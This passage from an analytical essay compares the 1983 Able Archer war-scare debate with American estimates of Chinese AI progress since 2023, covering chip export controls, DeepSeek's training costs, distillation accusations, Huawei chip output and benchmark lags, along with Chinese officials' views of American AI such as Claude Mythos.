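Able Archer 83 was one of NATO's annual exercises to practice the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and finally with an all-out nuclear attack. The participants were mostly headquarters staff. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed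 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany shortly after the exercise.

Gordievsky later said he had seen an urgent KGB telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. By his account, Moscow feared that the exercise might be hiding preparations for a real attack.

The advisory board's 1990 report gives this fear some support. The board read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and found that some features of the 1983 exercise were new or unusually realistic. Headquarters pretended to move through every stage of alert up to the highest, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy nuclear warheads. In the larger series of exercises that autumn, 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

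The board also found that the Soviet reaction was "unparalleled in scale". Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet forces suspended all other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

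In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The advisory board that had proposed the Team B exercise in 1975 called this judgment overconfident. It accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, that is, of assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. The board said this error had led analysts to overlook Soviet fear. Team B had blamed the same error for their failure to see Soviet ambition.

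### The case against a war scare

Miles objects that the board relied on Western sources, which cannot establish what Soviet leaders thought. He used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, along with interviews with former officials, and found no sign that anyone in power mistook the exercise for an attack.

The East German military knew the script of NATO's Able Archer exercise in advance. It reported that the nuclear part was there for the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the real world. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, East Germany's best spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to a test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and thought they would recognize a real order to launch.

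The Politburo met on 15 November, after the exercise, and discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to his attention. Miles contrasts this with the Politburo's meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. No copy of Gordievsky's telegram has turned up, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember one. Miles thinks Gordievsky probably misread a routine report of rumors, of the kind RYAN required stations to send.

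Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Eastern European officials may not have known everything that worried Soviet commanders, and retired officers may prefer to remember themselves as calm. Miles also cites the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when Soviet warning satellites reported American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his decision at once. Miles takes this as a sign that they did not expect an attack. But Petrov later said he doubted a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and he had little confidence in the new system. He could therefore have rejected this warning even if he feared war.

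The two sides also disagree about timing. Miles says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which would be an odd time for frightened commanders to end it. By the board's dates, the flight restrictions began three days before the exercise and lasted until the 10th. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an American after-action report to correct an earlier claim that Able Archer began on 2 November. That date would have made the restrictions look like a response to the exercise. Soviet commanders could still have been reacting to the larger NATO exercises already under way, or preparing for one they knew was coming.

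### Later releases

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe in 1983, complained in January 1989 that the agencies had neglected the episode, and his complaint led to the board's inquiry. The board cited his memorandum, but the government kept it secret. In 2019 the National Security Archive sued for its release, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

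The State Department published the memorandum in February 2021. In it, Perroots wrote that Soviet air units in East Germany had orders to load nuclear bombs on some of their fighter-bombers and keep them at 30 minutes' readiness. The following month, Miles (2021) repeated his own argument for general readers in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

The memorandum makes it harder to treat the Soviet air alert as routine, but it does not show that the commanders who gave the orders expected an attack. A commander may arm aircraft against an attack he considers very unlikely because being unprepared for it would be disastrous. The National Security Archive says that the Soviet records it published in 2018 show that concern about the risk of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the autumn of 1983. That concern could include fear of the new American missiles or of an accidental war,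 without any belief that Able Archer was cover for an attack.

The evidence supports the board's claim that Soviet forces took unusual precautions. Miles's account of the political leadership is better supported than the board's, since no published Soviet document shows that leaders thought an attack was imminent or considered striking first. Neither the board nor Miles established the popular claim that the exercise nearly started a nuclear war.

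### Two governments preparing for the worst

The Soviet worst case closely resembled Paul Nitze's, with the countries reversed. Nitze had imagined accurate Soviet missiles destroying American silos while civil defense protected the Soviet population from retaliation. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact leaders imagined that the new American MX and Trident D-5 missiles would destroy most Soviet forces, and that the missile defense Reagan proposed in March 1983 would stop the surviving missiles. Each government could see its own new missiles as a remedy for weakness while its rival saw them as preparation for a first strike.

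American precautions could have made the danger worse. When Perroots learned that Soviet forces were on alert, he advised against raising the alert level of American forces. The board thought he had acted on instinct and was lucky to be right. If American forces had matched the Soviet alert, Soviet officers would have seen the kind of war preparations they were supposed to report under RYAN.

American analysts were poorly placed to notice such a cycle. The agencies admitted in their 1984 estimate that they had not compared Soviet and American military moves in detail to see whether one had caused the other. Garthoff found the same omission in much earlier American estimates and attributed it partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

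Evidence that a rival is frightened can also make a government more cautious. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to do it. Some of his officials suspected instead that the Soviet alarm was propaganda, or that the British were exaggerating it to soften American policy.

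No clear evidence connects RYAN with Soviet positions on inspection. Fear of an American attack might have made Moscow more reluctant to let inspectors near its missiles, or more eager to send its own inspectors to American bases. The operation did not prevent an agreement, however. The KGB was still sending its East German partners monthly lists of possible attack preparations in April 1989, according to an account that Strategic Study India (2014) reposted. By then Soviet and American inspectors had been visiting each other's missile sites for months under the INF Treaty, which also abolished the Pershing II.

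## What alarming estimates of Chinese AI have been made in the United States since 2023, and how have they fared?

Since 2023 American officials, executives and analysts have often warned that China was catching up in AI or soon would. Their warnings concern the quality of Chinese models, China's supply of advanced chips, theft from American companies, and the aims of the Chinese government. Outsiders can check the quality of the models fairly well, because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test. The evidence on the other three is thinner. Over the same years, other Americans were too confident that China would stay far behind.

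### A phone chip in 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines used to make advanced chips. Officials hoped to keep Chinese factories from producing chips of the "14-nanometer" generation or newer (the number is a generation label, and smaller means newer). On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, identified the manufacturer as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

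Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted to end all U.S. technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. Raimondo told Congress in September that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale", and the next year she said the phone's processor was years behind American ones.

She was wrong about scale, since Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with chips of this kind. The government also had less reason to be surprised than it seemed, because TechInsights had found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. But she was right that the processor was years behind. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had reached that generation in 2018. In late 2025 SMIC's best process was still less advanced than the one TSMC introduced in 2020.

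The phone was good evidence that the controls leaked, and Gallagher's reading of it was a reasonable best estimate. It was weaker evidence about AI chips, which are much larger. If defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of chips that escape them is roughly

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. The phone's processor covered about 1.1 square centimeters and Huawei's main AI chip about 6.7. With one defect for every two square centimeters (an invented figure), 58% of the phone chips would be flawless but only about 4% of the AI chips. Manufacturers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts, so real yields are higher. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, double the share of a year before.

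### Forecasts that China would stay years behind

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. They were answering people who said that the United States could not regulate AI without losing to China. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also put the American lead at two or three years. That November he told an audience at Harvard that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back, but they had not.

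Later measurements suggest that the gap was never that wide. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability score, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Toner and her colleagues had less evidence in 2023, and their best estimate proved too high. Their policy argument does not depend entirely on that estimate, since a lead of several months may still leave some room for regulation.

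One reason for the error was that the controls were weaker than they sounded. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing power and a threshold for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the dominant American designer, reduced only the data-exchange speed and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. For about a year, until the government closed the gap in October 2023, Chinese firms could legally buy chips with nearly the full computing power of Nvidia's best product.

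Smuggling was another reason. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is awkward for policymakers, but appropriate when the evidence is poor.

### Two calls for a crash program

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He thought that by 2027 companies could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the intellectual work of a human expert. He also thought that whoever went on to build something much smarter might gain a decisive military advantage. He believed China could compete because it had 7-nanometer chips, could build power plants quickly, and could steal American research.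 Security at American AI companies was so poor, he argued, that Chinese spies would obtain the key breakthroughs within a year or two. He wanted the companies to lock down their research at once, and he expected the US government to end up running the work.

Aschenbrenner had some evidence of theft. Prosecutors had already charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files on the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Nobody has publicly shown that Chinese spies took the methods behind a leading American model, although a successful theft might well stay secret.

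The most important breakthrough of the following months reached China without any known espionage. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method, which other researchers then reproduced. Tighter security at American laboratories would have done little to prevent this if DeepSeek worked out the method itself. Aschenbrenner's account of Chinese espionage is a worst-case estimate in the strict sense, because he described what a determined government could do if it recognized the stakes, and asked Americans to plan on the assumption that it would.

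The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went further in November 2024. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The report documented Chinese state support for chips, computing centers and applied AI, and Beijing had said since 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither is evidence of a crash program to build AGI. China's cabinet issued a national AI plan in August 2025 that set targets for how widely people and businesses would use AI, not for reaching AGI first.

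Helberg made a claim about state intentions and presented a possibility as fact, much as Team B had done with Soviet aims. Some Chinese companies do say they are trying to build AGI, so he did not invent the ambition, but that does not mean the government has a program to do so.

China did have a secret state project, which Reuters compared to the Manhattan Project in December 2025, to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. According to Reuters, engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early in 2025. It worked but had not yet produced usable chips, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. In April 2025 the head of ASML said China would need "many, many years" to develop such a machine. He may still be right about one fit for mass production.

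### DeepSeek's cost and its chips

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, came out on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, the largest such loss on record, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". Investors had noticed that DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underlying R1, put the cost of training at $5.6 million. That figure assumed a price of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time that DeepSeek said it had used.

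Many people took this figure as the cost of matching American AI. DeepSeek had written that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

The number itself is believable. Developers estimate the calculations needed to train a model of this kind as

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and T is the number of tokens it learns from. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI lists the same figure, with its highest confidence rating. Spread over 2.788 million hours, that comes to about 330 trillion calculations per second for each chip, or a third of what an H800 can do in theory at standard precision. Developers commonly achieve that. The same table puts the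 original GPT-4, from March 2023, at more than six times as many calculations.

Other Americans thought DeepSeek was hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, also estimated about 50,000 chips, shared between DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it. But it thought about 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H800s and a weaker model, the H20, both of which had been legal to export to China when Nvidia sold them. It estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

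A large stock of chips does not contradict the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. That would have taken 57 days and used about 4% of a stock of 50,000. The rest could have served customers and run the experiments that DeepSeek left out of its cost figure. The two alarms did contradict each other, however, about why DeepSeek had succeeded. Better enforcement of chip controls might stop its successors if it had relied on a large illegal supply, but not if it had needed few chips.

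Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between them that month. He wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and had cost less to train, but that costs had been falling across the industry. He concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but later measurements of other Chinese models have mostly found lags within his range or shorter. SemiAnalysis's breakdown and Amodei's figure were reasonable best estimates. Wang's estimate was closer to a worst case, because he gave no source and assumed that every chip was of the banned kind.

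### Training on American models' outputs

The House Select Committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. The committee said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and altered its answers to suit the Communist Party. It also said that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips and had very probably trained on the outputs of American models, against their owners' rules. It recommended tighter export controls and better enforcement.

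The charge about altered answers has held up. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported censorship as well as security weaknesses. The public evidence on chips is still mostly statements by officials. In June 2025 one official told Reuters, without publishing proof, that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, while Nvidia said its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official, also without publishing proof, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, a later Nvidia generation that the United States does not let China buy.

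Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that they did not deliberately distill OpenAI's models, though web pages in their training data contained text that those models had written.

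Some Chinese companies probably trained on the outputs of American models, although their accusers compete with them and have not released their records. It is much less clear how much this helped. If each of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Anthropic's models yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, or 0.002% of V3's training text. But a small set of good examples can teach a model a particular skill. DeepSeek turned several small models into good reasoners using only about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1.

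The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot AI's latest model is weak at cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's outputs cannot easily learn what that model refuses to produce, but a shortage of chips or of specialized training could have the same effect. Nobody has shown that Chinese models would be much worse without the copied outputs, as they would have to be if China's progress rested on theft.

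### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

Huawei's Ascend 910C is China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Estimates of its output have differed widely.

| Source of estimate | Year covered | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2025 | about 800,000 |
| People close to Huawei's plans, quoted by Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | about 600,000 |
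| US officials, as Bloomberg reported in December 2025 | 2026 | a few million |

Part of the difference comes from what people count. Each 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, and some forecasts count these instead of finished chips. Kessler spoke of production capacity, but Huawei could also use dies it had obtained from Taiwan's TSMC through another company before TSMC discovered the arrangement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had more than two million of these TSMC dies. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, or 750,000 if a quarter failed during assembly.

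Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. A 910C needs eight stacks of fast memory, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had collected about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. That is enough for about 1.6 million chips in total. To make a few million in 2026 alone, Huawei would have needed a large new source of memory and more silicon than SMIC was known to produce. The officials' December figure therefore looks like a worst-case estimate, and the other three look like best estimates made with different information, though nobody outside Huawei has published an audited count.

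The highest estimate supported the most relaxed policy. According to Bloomberg, officials used it to justify letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip considerably better than the 910C. Trump approved the sales that month. The officials argued that Huawei could nearly meet China's needs, so a ban would only take customers away from American companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had been stressing Huawei's strength for months while opposing tight limits on American sales. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, by contrast, had concluded from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies that Washington should enforce the controls better.

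Supporters of strict export controls also cited low estimates. Kessler gave his figure to Congress while defending the controls, though he warned against taking comfort from it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who opposed selling H200s to China, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027.

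The estimate of Huawei's output mattered because it determined how much Nvidia's sales would expand China's supply of computing power. Suppose Nvidia sells China a million H200s, each worth about 1.27 Huawei chips in computing power. The sale multiplies China's new supply by more than seven if Huawei makes 200,000 chips that year, but adds only 42% if Huawei makes three million.

Comparisons of whole systems caused further confusion. In 2025 Huawei introduced a machine with about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system. It joined 384 Huawei chips, each with less than a third of the computing power of the Nvidia chip, and used about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's system. Even so, some American officials took the machine as a sign that Huawei had caught up.

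### Measuring the lag between models

Tests of the models themselves give firmer answers. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems, called benchmarks, in five fields. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. On CAISI's scale, the probability that a model solves a problem is

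p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)),

so 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a problem that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of about two months. Some of CAISI's results show how both estimates could have been made honestly.

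| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Software engineering, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cyberattack puzzles | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics problems were too easy to show a difference between the models. The gap was much wider on the two sets of problems that developers could not see in advance. Models may do better on public problems because their training data included similar ones, or because developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests because the Chinese model did badly on them.

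In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, in cyber skills. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between those of two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did markedly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

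CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, so some readers may suspect it of wanting to show that they work. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has less reason to want that, and it reached similar conclusions on cyber skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks, and GLM-5.2 lagged further on the simulated attacks. The institute thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried hard to get the best from them, and it warned readers not to extend the result to other skills.

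Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, a more recent open model from the same Chinese company, still scores only as well as closed models did six or seven months earlier.

### An open-weight lag is not a national lag

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones and found that the open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. They did not sort models by country, but newspapers and politicians can easily mistake this lag for China's distance from the United States because most of the best open models are Chinese. American companies also release open models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. That model scored slightly below Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6, so on published scores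 the gap between open and closed models was close to the gap between China and the United States that spring. The two gaps could differ widely if a leading Chinese company stopped releasing its best model openly.

The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly recalculated the scores from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The average difference in capability was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

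They also noted that the true lag might be larger, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their most capable systems. Chinese companies and the Chinese government may also have unreleased models, which tests of public models cannot reveal.

### "All but erased"

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Two days later Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. The evidence included K3's rank above the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, the design of web pages and other things that users see. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy as at a crossroads.

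The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, found it well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack once in ten tries, which only a few closed models had done before.

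These preliminary results show that Axios had generalized too far from a result about web design, though they cover only one field and do not prove that Kimi K3 was weak at everything else. The claim was too confident to count as either a best estimate or a worst-case estimate.

The estimates kept changing that autumn. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a Mozilla study that put the lag of open models at about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief had described the study as partly advocacy. On 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea wrote that Chinese models trailed by only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. He thought this cast doubt on the usefulness of export controls.

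Lea's 3% was the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. It does not mean that DeepSeek's model was 97% as capable or nearly as recent. As on CAISI's mathematics problems, good models all score near the top of a test that has become easy for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

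By late November there were signs that the gap might be widening instead. On another index, run by Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a difference of 28%, though the firm had just changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. If the nine-month forecast comes true, it will be hard to tell which of these restrictions was responsible.

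| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open and closed, any country | 4 months (6 if stricter) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
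| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |

### How much of a lead would be enough

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies slow development, but by no more than the American lead over China allowed. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt safe slowing down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

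Qian thinks that Americans discount the measured lag because they assume that China's other advantages will soon produce better models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but cannot turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips. Americans also point to well-known researchers who have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Team B made a similar mistake when it took the size of the Soviet research program on detecting submarines as a sign that the program had succeeded.

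Qian calls the problem more psychological than technical. That is a little unfair, since people with a darker view of China have reason to want a larger lead, but they should be able to say how large. When the Biden administration prepared its chip controls in 2022, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and Amodei asked for nearly the same thing four years later. That goal has no upper limit, so a lead of eight months or even two years can seem too small.

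## How do Chinese officials and analysts judge American AI programs?

Chinese officials believe Washington wants to stay as far ahead in AI as it can, and they see that goal as a threat. They say the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold back Chinese companies. Since the spring of 2026, they have also worried about American models that are good at breaking into computer systems. Chinese scholars and engineers disagree more among themselves, and some want to work with Americans on safety. Outsiders know almost nothing about what China's intelligence services conclude in private.

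### How strong American AI looks from China

Chinese engineers tend to rate American AI highly. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He blamed a shortage of computing power. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said the gap might be widening. Both men ran programs that needed more chips, so they had some reason to stress how far behind they were.

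China's leaders have also admitted that China is behind. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face the gaps squarely", and Zhu quotes this line in *AI Empowerment of National Security* when setting out what China should do.

Less is known about Chinese military opinion. For a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found that defense experts described technical problems that might keep China's own forces from benefiting from AI. Those articles predate the models that worried Beijing in 2026.

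### Export controls and "winning the race"

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless the next day. In the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described the accusation as further evidence of American "technological hegemony" and of a "monopoly on computing power". It added, correctly, that American companies use distillation too, but this doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

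Chinese critics can quote many statements by American leaders that treat AI as a race to be won. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy objects that such language now dominates American policy discussions. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in an interview republished by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that the last three administrations all worked from the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. Jake Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead supports her view.

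The same complaint shaped the first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives a similar account and reports that some Americans complained privately that the talks had not dealt seriously with safety. The Chinese delegation may have cared little about safety, or may have thought the controls were the more urgent danger.

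The charge that security is only an excuse is overstated, because Washington has also restricted its allies' access to AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two new models. An order that broad suggests officials feared the models themselves as well as Chinese competition.

### The minister's warnings about Mythos

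Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In September 2025 he accused unnamed countries of "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony" (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, China Daily, 2025). The following April he wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, that the use of AI in the US-Israeli war with Iran had shown how much the technology would change warfare. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) quotes him as wanting security work to shift toward "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping".

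That same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and shared it with a limited group of organizations, at first mostly large American companies, so they could fix the flaws in their systems. In September Chen published a longer article in the magazine of China's internet regulator. He cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and wrote that such abilities posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

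*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Western governments had issued similar warnings about AI and hacking. On this subject, Chen's article reads more like a best estimate than a worst case, because he described what the models could do without claiming an attack was coming. He did not mention China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

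Chen listed six risks and put political security ahead of Mythos, warning that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumors and stir up confrontation. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes Chen's article as one of the clearest accounts of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen also called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", as translated in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

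Some officials seem to have been more worried in private. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* reports, citing unnamed people, that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. The article also quotes Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who warned that American AI companies could collect customers' data and pass it to the US government or military.

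Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, gave the most dramatic description when he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in a June speech. He used the same speech to promote his company's alternative, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026).

Other Chinese observers took the announcement more calmly. A commentary in China-US Focus presented the "Mythos Moment" as proof of the flaws of Western technological hegemony, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found a "slightly-grudging esteem" for Anthropic in the Chinese technology press and little doubt about its claims. Some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI" because Dario Amodei supports export controls, but Chinese programmers still like its coding tool.

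### The Pentagon and the AI companies

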